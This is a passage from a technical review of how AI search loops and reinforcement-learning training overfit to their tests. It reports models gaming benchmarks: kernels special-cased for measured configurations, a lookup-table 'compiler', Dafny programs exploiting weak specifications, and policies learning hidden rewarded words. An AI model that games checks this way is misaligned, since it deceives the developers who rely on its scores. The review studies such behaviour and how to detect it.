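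Each task had three measured configurations (settings such as input size). The score combined a kernel's speed on all three and fell to zero if any output was wrong. A run started from a working kernel and lasted 10 to 15 rounds. Gallego then measured the surviving kernel once on a fourth configuration, whose results had not influenced the search.

The 65 runs produced 53 wins, meaning kernels at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. Sixteen of the 53 failed to show a 5% gain on the held-out configuration. Of those 16, ten were slower than the starting kernel, four ran at about the same speed and two gave wrong answers. No prompt had asked the models to game the benchmark.

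In nine of the 16 failures, the model had tuned the kernel for the measured configurations and neglected the rest. One cryptographic task combines d tables of numbers, and d was 2 in every measured configuration. In outline, Opus's kernel looked like this:

```
if (d == 2) {
    // three multiplications, arranged by hand
} else {
    // general method, never tuned
}
```

The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, which had d = 3 and different arithmetic, it ran at 0.90 times the starting kernel's speed. The task description forbade fixing such values in advance. The kernel technically complied, because it read d at run time and then branched on it.

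This kind of failure can also happen without a branch, in which case searching the code for suspicious conditions cannot find it. In another task, Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a small lookup table. The measured configurations used the routine three times per thread, and the kernel became 2.10 times as fast. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, which overflowed the processor's fastest storage and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original.

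Two more failures were wrong answers from code that the search never ran. Gemini wrote separate arithmetic for two number systems, but the measured configurations used only one. The code for the other contained a wrong constant. GPT-5.5 wrote the same code with the right constant and kept most of its speedup. Gemini's mistake looks more like an undetected bug than a fit to the tests, although the score gave the model no reason to check that code.

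In three other cases, the kernel's design suited a statistical property of the measured cases. One task sorts points into buckets, and the measured data spread them evenly. In the held-out data, a single bucket received about 38% of the traffic. Gemini's kernel was 6.87 times as fast as the original on the measured data, but only 1.02 times as fast on the held-out data. The measured data resemble the tests in the running example, which never include a long list.

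The last two of the 16 had an innocent explanation, because the held-out configuration was already running close to the hardware's limit. The other 14, or 26% of the 53 wins, had a real fault.

### What happened when the held-out case leaked

The 16 failures exclude Gallego's fourth kind, because those kernels passed. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels contained code written specifically for it. Counting them as failures would raise the total to 18 of 53, or 34%.

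To test whether the disclosure caused this, Gallego ran the three tasks again with each model, once with the original description and once with the revealing details removed. With the original description, four of the nine runs produced special code for the held-out configuration. Without the details, none of those four combinations of model and task did. One other run without the details covered the held-out configuration, but that configuration was a published standard, and the kernel handled every configuration in its range equally well.

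On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original with the test details to 0.68 times without them. Gallego concludes that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. One pair of runs is weak evidence for that, especially since the other two models failed the same task with the details and passed without them. Overall, seven of nine kernels passed with the details and eight of nine without them. There is stronger evidence that the special code disappeared.

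All the experiments ran on one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, with one run for each combination of task and model. Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs. One gave nearly the same result, and one again lost speed on the held-out configuration, but through a different shortcut. The third produced no improvement. An AI model classified the failures, and a second one, without seeing the first one's answers, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases.

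The models also received much more than a score. After each round, they got an identifying label, a speed and a correctness verdict for every measured configuration. In one run, GPT-5.5 justified a shortcut on the grounds that the benchmark sizes were already known. The experiment therefore shows what selection by score does when a model can identify the measured cases, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could work out hidden cases from scores.

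Less detailed feedback would probably not have prevented the branch on d = 2. That kernel really was faster on the measured configurations, so one bit of feedback per round would have been enough for the search to keep it. Gallego's theorem about one-bit comparisons is a general version of this point.

### One bit per query

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested agents that could not identify the test cases. Agents built on Claude Opus developed machine-learning models for eight datasets, covering tables, images, text and human preferences. An agent could look at the training data but could use the validation set only to have its models scored. The researchers kept a separate holdout set that the agents never queried.

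When the agents received exact scores, their validation and holdout results stayed close throughout the search on all eight datasets. The researchers then replaced the scores with a one-bit version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. After each query, the agent learned only whether its model had a lower validation error than the best so far. The search ended after 50 queries or seven improvements.

The agents still did as well as those with exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. With only three runs per condition, the slight advantage could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer.

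The one-bit answers also give a useful guarantee. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. If the search reaches seven improvements, the other six must fall somewhere among the remaining 49 queries, which allows about 14 million different transcripts. That is about 24 bits, compared with 49 if every answer were free to vary. The description-length argument then limits the difference between validation error and true error to

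sqrt( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where N is the number of possible transcripts, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure for that improvement. With 5,000 examples and a total failure chance of 5% split equally seven ways, the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. Without the cap on improvements, it would be about 6 points. The researchers had to fix both limits before the search, since choosing them afterwards would invalidate the count.

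A sharper inequality reduced the bounds for the five classification tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The observed differences between the validation set and the holdout were at most 1.9 points. The new bounds, unlike those for 20 hidden tests, are tight enough to confirm that some later models were really better than earlier ones.

### Why a short strategy can carry little about a test set

The same study tested how much information the winning strategies contained. A second agent read the record of a search that had used exact scores and condensed the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens. A third agent received only this text and the training data to build a model from. It could not see the validation set, the first agent's code or any scores.

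In 38 of 41 attempts, the third agent's model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. The successful descriptions were ordinary technical shorthand. A slightly longer one, for an image classifier, listed the network type, layer widths, learning rate and batch size. With a blank description, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's opening attempt, so the descriptions did contain useful information.

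A text this short cannot describe a validation set in detail. If a token can be any of 100,000 words or word pieces, 32 tokens hold at most about 530 bits, while the labels of 5,000 images in ten equally common classes contain about 16,600. The third agent also had no validation images to match with any labels that did get through.

This argument gives a weak formal guarantee. For 530 bits and 5,000 examples, the bound is about 20 percentage points, and it covers only the third agent's model. The bound treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, while real descriptions use a small set of familiar terms. The researchers acknowledge this and use the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity.

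The test could also miss mild overfitting, because its 5% tolerance allows a classifier with 94% accuracy to drop by 4.7 points. The holdout gives better evidence against mild overfitting, since the original models did almost as well on it as on the validation set.

The researchers tried to cause severe overfitting to check that the method could detect it. They let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. For some datasets, they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had used the validation data for training.

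Descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation result at each of these 38 checkpoints. They also failed at six of the other 64, so a failed reproduction is a warning rather than proof. Because the experiment changed the agents' access, their instructions and sometimes the data all at once, it does not show what an agent with the same aggressive instructions would do if it could see only scores. Such an agent might try something like the boosting attack on leaderboards.

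*SpecBench* reports an extreme case in which the agent could see some of the tests. The coding agent's C "compiler" was a lookup table of precomputed answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

### Promoting only proven improvements

The one-bit ladder keeps any model that scores higher, even if the difference is due to luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method, REUSE. It replaces the current system only when the evidence for an improvement is strong, and reveals to the model only which candidate was promoted, if any.

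The method accounts for three ways a worse system can be promoted. The best-scoring of several candidates may just be the luckiest. A long search makes many comparisons, so some will give the wrong result. The search also reuses the same evaluation data, so later candidates depend on earlier results from that data.

REUSE deals with the third problem by counting possible histories, as in the description-length argument. Suppose each round has K candidates and p promotions have occurred before round t. Those promotions could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. REUSE divides the total accepted chance of error, α, over all these possibilities, so that each comparison gets

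α / ( t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) )

The first two factors in the denominator ensure that the shares for all rounds and all numbers of promotions add up to no more than α.

Suppose a search tests eight candidates per round and has made one promotion before its third round. That promotion could have happened in either of two rounds and gone to any of eight candidates, which makes 16 histories. With eight new candidates for each history, there are 128 possible comparisons. If α is 5%, each comparison gets an error chance of about five in a million.

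The test counts only tasks on which one system succeeds and the other fails. If there are 100 such tasks, the candidate must win 73 of them, whereas an ordinary test with a 5% error chance would require 59. This stricter threshold makes the probability at least 95% that every promotion in the whole search is a real improvement, provided that the promotion decisions are the only information to leave the evaluation set.

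Sun and colleagues tried this on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each promotion rule 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. With 2,000 evaluation examples, five of the eight rules gave these results:

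| Promotion rule | False promotions | All promotions | Real gain, points | Overstatement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round | 75 | 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite | 89 | 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 | 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% split over 1,600 comparisons | 0 | 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 | 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Elite modifies one of the four highest-scoring systems found so far. Sun and colleagues modelled this rule on the algorithm-discovery system AlphaEvolve. Elite's false promotions made up 20.7% of the total, the highest share of any rule, while REUSE had none. The last column shows how much the evaluation set overstated the final system's gain.

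Most of this difference seems to come from demanding evidence rather than from hiding scores. The rule with a plain 5% test also showed the model every score, but only 2% of its promotions were false. Splitting the 5% over all 1,600 possible comparisons removed false promotions, again with the scores visible. Progress under that rule was much slower with only 2,000 examples, but with 10,000 it gained 6.90 points, compared with 7.19 for REUSE. Many of the false promotions under the looser rules were probably tiny gains from chance rather than from adapting to the evaluation set.

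The comparison also favours REUSE because it first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and used the evaluation set only about four times per run. In a variant that tested one candidate on the evaluation set every round, REUSE again made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 examples.

The final test still matters when the screening is poor. With only 500 development examples and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current system. When Sun and colleagues removed the test, there were six false promotions in ten runs. All of this evidence comes from one classification task with a limited set of settings, so it may not apply to models that write whole programs.

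### Recognising the test cases

The studies become easier to reconcile when we compare how often each loop scored something on the same cases, and whether its candidates could recognise those cases:

| Setting | Cases | Scores per case | Could a candidate recognise the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets, one-bit answers | 5,000 or more | 0.01 or less | No |
| Eight datasets, exact scores | 5,000 or more | about 0.1 or less | No |
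| Covertype, smaller evaluation set | 2,000 | up to 0.8 | No |
| Graphics kernels | 3 | 3 to 5 | Yes, from values available at run time |
| Running example | 20 | 8 | Partly, from properties of the input |

The first three settings produced little overfitting. Even the worst rule on Covertype overstated a gain of nearly seven points by only half a point. Among the search loops, the kernels had the most scores per case and the easiest cases to recognise. Over a quarter of their wins had a real fault.

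Two of the experiments changed what the models knew about the test cases. When Gallego removed the description of the held-out configuration, the special code for it disappeared. When the agents on the eight datasets got access to the validation examples, along with aggressive instructions, they began to train on those examples. This is fairly good evidence that recognizing test cases matters, since a model that can't tell them from other cases has to do well on both.

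The evidence about the amount of feedback is weaker. In theory, more bits allow more overfitting, but the only direct comparison here, between one-bit answers and exact scores, found little overfitting with either. Nobody varied the feedback for the kernels, though doing so would have been a better test because those programs could use the feedback.

Recognition cannot explain every failure either. The kernel that assumed evenly filled buckets fitted a pattern common to all the test cases rather than recognising any particular one. More test cases with the same pattern would not have exposed it.

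A program in the running example could branch on a list's length or sign, much as Opus's kernel branched on d. Gallego's models had their configurations from the start, but the policy isn't given the lists in the suite, so it would have to find by trial and error which branches raise its score. It does get more scores per test than any of the loops, though, and its weights carry what it learns from one problem to the next.

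## What happens when a policy is trained on the same problems for many epochs?

A search loop leaves a program behind, so Gallego could open the kernels and find the branch on d = 2. Training leaves only changed weights, and researchers have to infer from scores what the policy has learned. The usual warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising after success on other problems has stopped improving. That pattern can have several causes:

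- **Knowledge of tests:** the policy's programs fit the tests that scored them and do worse on fresh tests for the same problem.
- **Memorised answers:** the policy gives the right answer to a training problem without working it out, and would fail if someone changed the numbers.
- **Narrower skill:** the policy really does solve the training problems more reliably, but the improvement does not carry over to other problems.

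Most of the experiments used mathematics problems, where the checker holds a single answer instead of a test suite. In those runs, a memorised answer is the closest equivalent to a leaked test.

### Agents that memorised game levels

Researchers saw reinforcement learning overfit well before they applied it to language models. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that agents with the same perfect training reward could perform very differently on test. Adding randomness during training, a common precaution, did not reliably prevent or reveal the overfitting.

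In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda game scored close to the maximum on that level, but on other levels they often did worse than an agent that moved at random. Training on more levels helps. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and some games needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test scores. In a maze game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a sizeable gap remained even with 20,000 training mazes.

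*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another early experiment, which tested whether agents could learn arbitrary facts about their reward. The experiment multiplied parts of the reward by random numbers, then measured the agents on the original reward. Agents trained on one seed, which fixes the starting conditions, easily memorised the random part, but those trained on 100 seeds mostly learned the real pattern until the whole reward was randomised and there was no real pattern to learn.

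These agents can see a level while they play it, whereas a language model never sees its hidden tests. The agents also start with no skills, while a language model can often solve many of the problems before training. The results still suggest that memorising is easiest when there are few distinct problems.

### How many repeats are harmless?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of reusing problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In one part of the study, they fixed the total number of problem visits and varied how often they repeated each problem. With a total of 10,000 visits, for example, a run could use 10,000 problems once each or 400 problems 25 times each. They kept the mix of difficulty the same and always ordered the problems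 from easy to hard.

Repeating the training problems up to 25 times hardly changed success on 500 other problems, but 100 repeats produced clear signs of overfitting. Tan and colleagues conclude that the total number of training steps matters more than the number of distinct problems, as long as reuse is moderate.

The running example's ten epochs are well within that range, but "harmless" here means only that the policy did no worse on other problems. A policy could memorise the answers to all 400 problems and still pass this check if it also learned to solve new ones. The design also confounds repetition with lack of variety, because a run with 100 repeats has only a hundredth as many distinct problems.

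*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with a limit of this order. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,209 mathematics problems, 128 per step. Accuracy on other problems stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, when each training problem had come up about 106 times. Accuracy on the training problems had not levelled off after 2,000 steps. However, a model may also stop improving because it has learned all it can from this kind of problem, regardless of how often each one is repeated.

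The plateau can come much sooner. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH collection for 20 epochs in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. The model made eight attempts at each problem in each epoch, so each problem produced 160 rewards, as in the running example. For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and on 500 validation problems rose together. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation success stayed around 72%.

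This is consistent with the finding that 25 repeats are harmless, because Tan and colleagues compared runs of equal length, while Chen and colleagues kept extending one run. The extra epochs neither reduced nor improved validation success.

Training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 lowered pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem succeeds, on two harder collections of problems. It fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while success on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. The policy's attempts had become less varied, so it solved fewer of the problems that need a lucky or unusual approach.

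Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to further training on problems the policy can already solve. During training, the share of problems with at least seven successes in eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. In a separate experiment, they updated the policy only on problems with no successes, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the untrained model. A group of failures can still change the weights in their set-up because a wrong answer scores −1. Updating on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

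This is good evidence of narrower skill, but some of the extra 8.4 points on the training problems could come from memorised answers. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as more reliable solving, though memorisation could produce the same success rates. Testing the policy on the same problems with different numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, saw a similar split when they trained the same base model on 17,000 problems. The training reward rose for more than 700 steps, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, stalled after about 140. They also compared which validation problems each checkpoint could solve. Later checkpoints kept solving problems that earlier ones had failed, but they also failed some that earlier ones had solved. This loss was often above 10% and reached 35% between some distant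 checkpoints.

Accuracy can stall while the policy is still learning, because it forgets about as fast as it learns. This can happen even if the policy has learned nothing about the checker. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact step at which accuracy stalled is uncertain.

### A growing gap without hidden tests

The Dafny run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language with a checker that tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. The policy earned 1 for a proved program, 0.1 for one that compiled but was not proved, and 0 otherwise. The run used 618 training problems and 265 validation problems.

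| Point in the run | Epoch | Training reward | Validation reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | not measured | 0.022 | – |
| Best validation result | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.013 |
| Last validation result | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.212 |

The thesis treats the widening gap as a sign of overfitting. The size of the gap is uncertain because each training step covered only 16 problems. If the training rewards in the table come from single steps, chance could shift them by about 0.1. The run made an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier, but thirteen epochs with eight attempts per problem produce only about 65,600 training rewards, so the number of calls does not measure how much the rewards revealed.

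Whatever its exact size, the gap cannot come from knowledge of hidden tests. There were none, since the prompt contained the specification that the checker used. A memorised program or a narrower skill could explain the gap, but the run does not distinguish between them.

The policy did exploit the checker in another way, by using flaws in the specifications. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only a result of at least 0, so a program that always returned 0 earned the full reward. Another specification included a helper function that computed the required farm area, and the policy called it. Both examples came from the validation problems, so the exploits also worked outside training. Such exploits would raise both the training and validation rewards and leave the gap between them unchanged. Learning a test author's habits can have the same effect.

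The second run in the thesis used 919 problems from a wider collection, with poorly specified tasks filtered out. Validation reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by epoch 7, but training reward also fell, to 0.090. The gap between them had disappeared, along with most of the improvement. This run used different problems, a different output format and fewer epochs than the first, so it does not show that better specifications prevent overfitting.

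### One problem and more than a million attempts

Wang and colleagues took reuse to its limit by training on a single problem. The task is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail, and the last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The result is about 12.70, but the dataset lists the answer as 12.8. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts in total.

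The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gave the listed answer almost every time within 100 steps. Its success rate on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached after training on the 1,209 problems. Much of this improvement did not depend on the reward, since the score still rose to 63.4% when Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output. They found that part of the gain from training comes from fixing the format of the model's answers. The scores are slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark.

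The model's solutions to the training problem became stranger over time. At step 500, it still showed ordinary working. By step 1,300, it wrote longer solutions in different styles. At step 1,860, it mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages and scraps of code. Its solutions to other problems remained readable, and it still got 74% of them right. Wang and colleagues put the start of overfitting at about step 1,400, after more than 1.4 million attempts. With a different training problem, overfitting began after about 1,800 steps.

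The gibberish alone does not show that the model had memorised the answer, since the text still contained the correct calculation. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the rest of the text readable. Training also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but this was evidently too weak to prevent the gibberish.

The incorrect label provides better evidence. In 128 samples from the untrained model, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% in 12.8. Training made 12.8 the more common answer, although 12.7 is more accurate. The problem statement does not mention 12.8, so the model could only have learned from the reward that the checker accepted it. Picking out an answer that the model already gives 6.3% of the time takes only about 4 bits of information.

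Wang and colleagues also trained the model with other labels:

| Label | Did training converge on it? | Success on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (listed) | Yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | Yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong) | No | 64.4% |

The untrained model sometimes answered 4, so the reward could reinforce that answer, and the model learned it even though it is far from correct. The model had practically no chance of writing 929725, so it never got the reward that would have taught it the number. GRPO cannot find a long table of hidden outputs for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues used 929725 as the label, the model's success on other problems was about the same as with no reward.

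The experiment shows that a policy can learn a checker's answer from scores alone, even when that answer is wrong. The policy may have memorised the answer to this one problem, or picked up a bad method, such as careless rounding, that happens to produce 12.8. The lower score with the label 4 suggests that learning a wrong answer can also damage the model's general skill.

### A hidden word that earns reward

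Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment with a hidden check unrelated to the task. The AI company asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded stories that contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
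|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

Even "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100, and the share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any word, however rare, but that rarer words take longer to spread. The evidence for the rarest words is thin. All the percentages match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" had appeared just once before training. The claim also depends on the model writing the word at least occasionally, which it practically never does with the label 929725.

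The stories are the most direct evidence that a policy can learn the content of a hidden check from rewards. A memorised maths answer could partly come from the model's own calculation, but the topic of an ancient forest gives the model no reason to use the word "Tuesday".

A hidden word is much easier to learn than a hidden test. The model can add the word to any story and collect the reward, while knowing one test helps only if the program also passes the others, or at least more of them. The policy in the hidden-word experiment also received about 12,800 rewards for one prompt, compared with 160 in the running example.

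In further runs, Prime Intellect combined a hidden reward for the word "silver" with a visible reward for following writing rules:

| How the visible rules counted | Visible reward | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All the rules had to hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
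| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Prime Intellect's explanation is that the hidden reward has more influence when the policy cannot improve its visible reward. The exact order of the rows may not be reliable, because the results come from one small model, with a single figure for each setting.

This explanation applies only partly to code tests. When a problem is too hard to solve properly, GRPO may have only flawed programs to reinforce. But once every program passes the test suite, the policy has no separate hidden reward left to pursue.

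### Wrong programs that pass every time

Zhang used a weak test suite and a stronger one to find out how false positives affect a policy during training. This experiment comes closest to the running example.

Random errors in the reward matter less than false positives. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs for the running example, four are correct, four start from a best sum of 0, and eight crash. If the checker reverses 15% of its results at random, a correct program earns 0.85 on average and any other program earns 0.15. The group average is about 0.33, so over many groups the flawed programs score below average and training makes them less likely.

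Now suppose the checker makes no random errors, but the test suite has no list of only negative numbers. The four correct programs and the four flawed ones all earn 1, which is above the group average of 0.5, so training reinforces the flawed programs in every epoch.

Zhang cites two 2026 studies that illustrate the difference between random and systematic scoring errors. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors in up to 15% of the scores did little harm to training. When Egashira and colleagues planted systematic false positives in arithmetic problems, training stalled at a poor result or collapsed.

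Zhang's experiment used false positives that already existed in MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks. Zhang registered the main comparisons and criteria before collecting the results. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks with each suite, using five random seeds and 400 steps per run. Each trained model then wrote eight programs for each of 292 other tasks, and Zhang scored all the programs with generated tests.

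The models trained on the stronger suite did 0.20 percentage points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to call the weak suite harmless on average if the upper bound on this difference was below 1.5 points and the share of false positives did not grow. The upper bound was 0.75 points. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the generated tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference that chance could explain.

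Zhang examined all 2,821 of these false positives and judged 47.57% to be wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of about 36% to 61%. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty generated test, an invalid input or a timeout. The estimate was initially 68.84% but fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

The mistakes also occurred where Zhang expected them. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked which ones passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. On the 77 training tasks with at least one such program, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The untrained models had already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak suite selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones.

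Two other small models gave similar results. The share of false positives stayed flat during training in one and fell slightly in the other. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. The test could detect a rise of about 0.43 points per 100 steps in one model, but in the other it would have missed a total rise of four points about 63% of the time.

### What the null result can exclude

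The flat share of false positives is better evidence about leakage than the 0.20-point difference. The generated tests are stricter than the original ones, but the difference in strictness stays the same during training. If the policy were learning to pass the three original tests in particular, a growing share of its rewarded programs should fail the generated ones, but Zhang found no such rise.

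Zhang's runs were short, however. The reward counts and pass rates imply that each 400-step run generated about 6,400 programs, or eight attempts at each of two tasks per step. That amounts to 3.2 epochs and about 26 rewards per task. Even the 800-step runs covered only 6.4 epochs, with about 51 rewards per task. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the gap between training and validation appeared only after epoch 5.

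The proportion of rewarded programs that are false positives can stay nearly flat even as the policy produces more false positives. On tasks where every passing program from the untrained model had been a false positive, 94.6% of the rewarded programs in groups with both passes and failures were false positives. That proportion could rise only slightly, even if the policy got much better at passing the weak tests. In one model's 800-step runs, false positives rose as a proportion of all programs by one estimate, but a second estimate was consistent with no change. The rise came mostly early in training, when the overall pass rate was also rising.

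The effect on other tasks was small, but both sets of runs improved on the untrained model by only about 2 points on average. With an upper bound of 0.75 points, the weak suite could still have reduced that improvement by more than a third. Zhang notes that the experiment could not reliably detect a true difference of 0.2 to 1.5 points.

An average over all tasks could also miss harm to a few. On 47 other MBPP tasks with weak original tests, the stronger suite gave the first model an advantage of 1.60 points, but the difference for a second model was 1.39 points in the opposite direction, so the advantage may be due to chance. Zhang limits the conclusions to short tasks and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Within those limits, the experiment makes a large loss of general skill unlikely, but it does not show that longer training is safe.

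### No run isolates learned tests

The number of rewards per problem varied enormously between the experiments:

| Run | Rewards per problem | What the checker held | Second set of tests for the training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 400 steps | 26 | About three tests | Yes, stricter and from another source |
| MBPP, 800 steps | 51 | About three tests | Yes, stricter and from another source |
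| Dafny, first run | 106 | A specification shown in the prompt | No |
| MATH, 20 epochs | 160 | One answer | No |
| Hidden word | about 12,800 | One word | No |
| One training problem | about 1.9 million | One answer | No |

None of these experiments isolates what a policy has learned about particular hidden tests. Doing so would require training for many epochs on the same code tests, then evaluating the policy on new tests for the same problems. Zhang's experiment had a second set of tests but ran for few epochs, and the longer runs had no second set.

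The experiments with the wrong label and the hidden word show that rewards alone can teach a policy something arbitrary about its checker, if the policy sometimes produces the rewarded output by chance. They do not show that this happens with 160 rewards and a suite of 20 tests, where a policy earns reward mostly by programming correctly.

The evidence on reuse also gives only limited support for a test leak. In the MATH run, training success kept rising for 15 epochs after validation success levelled off, even though the checker had no test suite to leak. A developer who sees the same pattern in a code run therefore cannot tell from those two curves whether the policy has learned anything about the tests.

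## How fine-grained should the reward be?

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit about the hidden tests, but GRPO learns nothing from it when all 16 programs in a group fail. A finer reward gives those failures different scores, so the policy can learn from them. It can also reveal more about the hidden tests, so the developer has to trade learning speed against leakage.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained the same model under different reward formulas. They provide good evidence about learning speed but very little about leakage.

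### The formulas

Suppose a suite has T tests in a fixed order. A program passes k of them in total and j of them before its first failure. The main options are:

- **Pass/fail reward:** 1 if k = T, and 0 otherwise
- **Fractional reward:** k / T
- **Prefix reward:** j / T
- **Squared prefix reward:** (j / T)²
- **Staged reward:** fixed credit for milestones such as running without a crash, with more for passing tests

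*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses a staged reward with four steps. A program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, 0.6 if it also prints something, and 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T if it passes k of the T tests. A simpler version gives 0.2 to any program that runs but prints a wrong answer.

In the running example, suppose that test 7 is the only list of negative numbers and that no test has the answer 0. Three programs would then earn:

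| Reward | Always prints 0 | Starts from a best sum of 0 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Prefix | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Squared prefix | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Staged, four steps | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Staged, 0.2 for running | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The fractional and prefix rewards both have 21 possible values here, but they reveal different things. A fractional reward of 0.95 shows that the program failed one test, but not which one. A prefix reward of 0.30 identifies test 7 as the first failure but gives no information about tests 8 to 20. Either kind of feedback can cut the search for a 10-test answer table from a million tries to 31. Shuffling the tests before every run would stop the prefix reward from identifying the failed test, but a program that fails one test would then earn anything from 0 to 0.95, depending on where that test fell in the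 order.

Squaring the prefix reward adds no information, because each value has one square, but it changes how programs compare with their group's average. Suppose four of 16 programs fail the first test, eight pass 12 tests before failing, and four are correct. Under the prefix reward, the middle eight earn 0.6 and the average is 0.55, so GRPO makes them slightly more likely. Under the squared reward, they earn 0.36 and the average is 0.43, so GRPO makes them less likely.

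### Credit for getting further through the suite

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, compared three of these formulas on a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-2507. They trained it with GRPO on about 8,700 prompts built from 4,500 contest problems, and changed only the reward. They then tested the results on two sets of problems, with 167 and 175 problems, from the LiveCodeBench benchmark:

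| Reward in training | First set, % solved | Second set, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Pass/fail | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Prefix | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared prefix | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Pass/fail training barely improved the model, and the prefix reward did about four points better. Fu and colleagues explain that under pass/fail, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Each figure averages 16 evaluation runs, which removes most of the luck in sampling answers but not the luck in training. With only one result per formula, the squared reward's two-point lead is less certain than the four-point lead over pass/fail.

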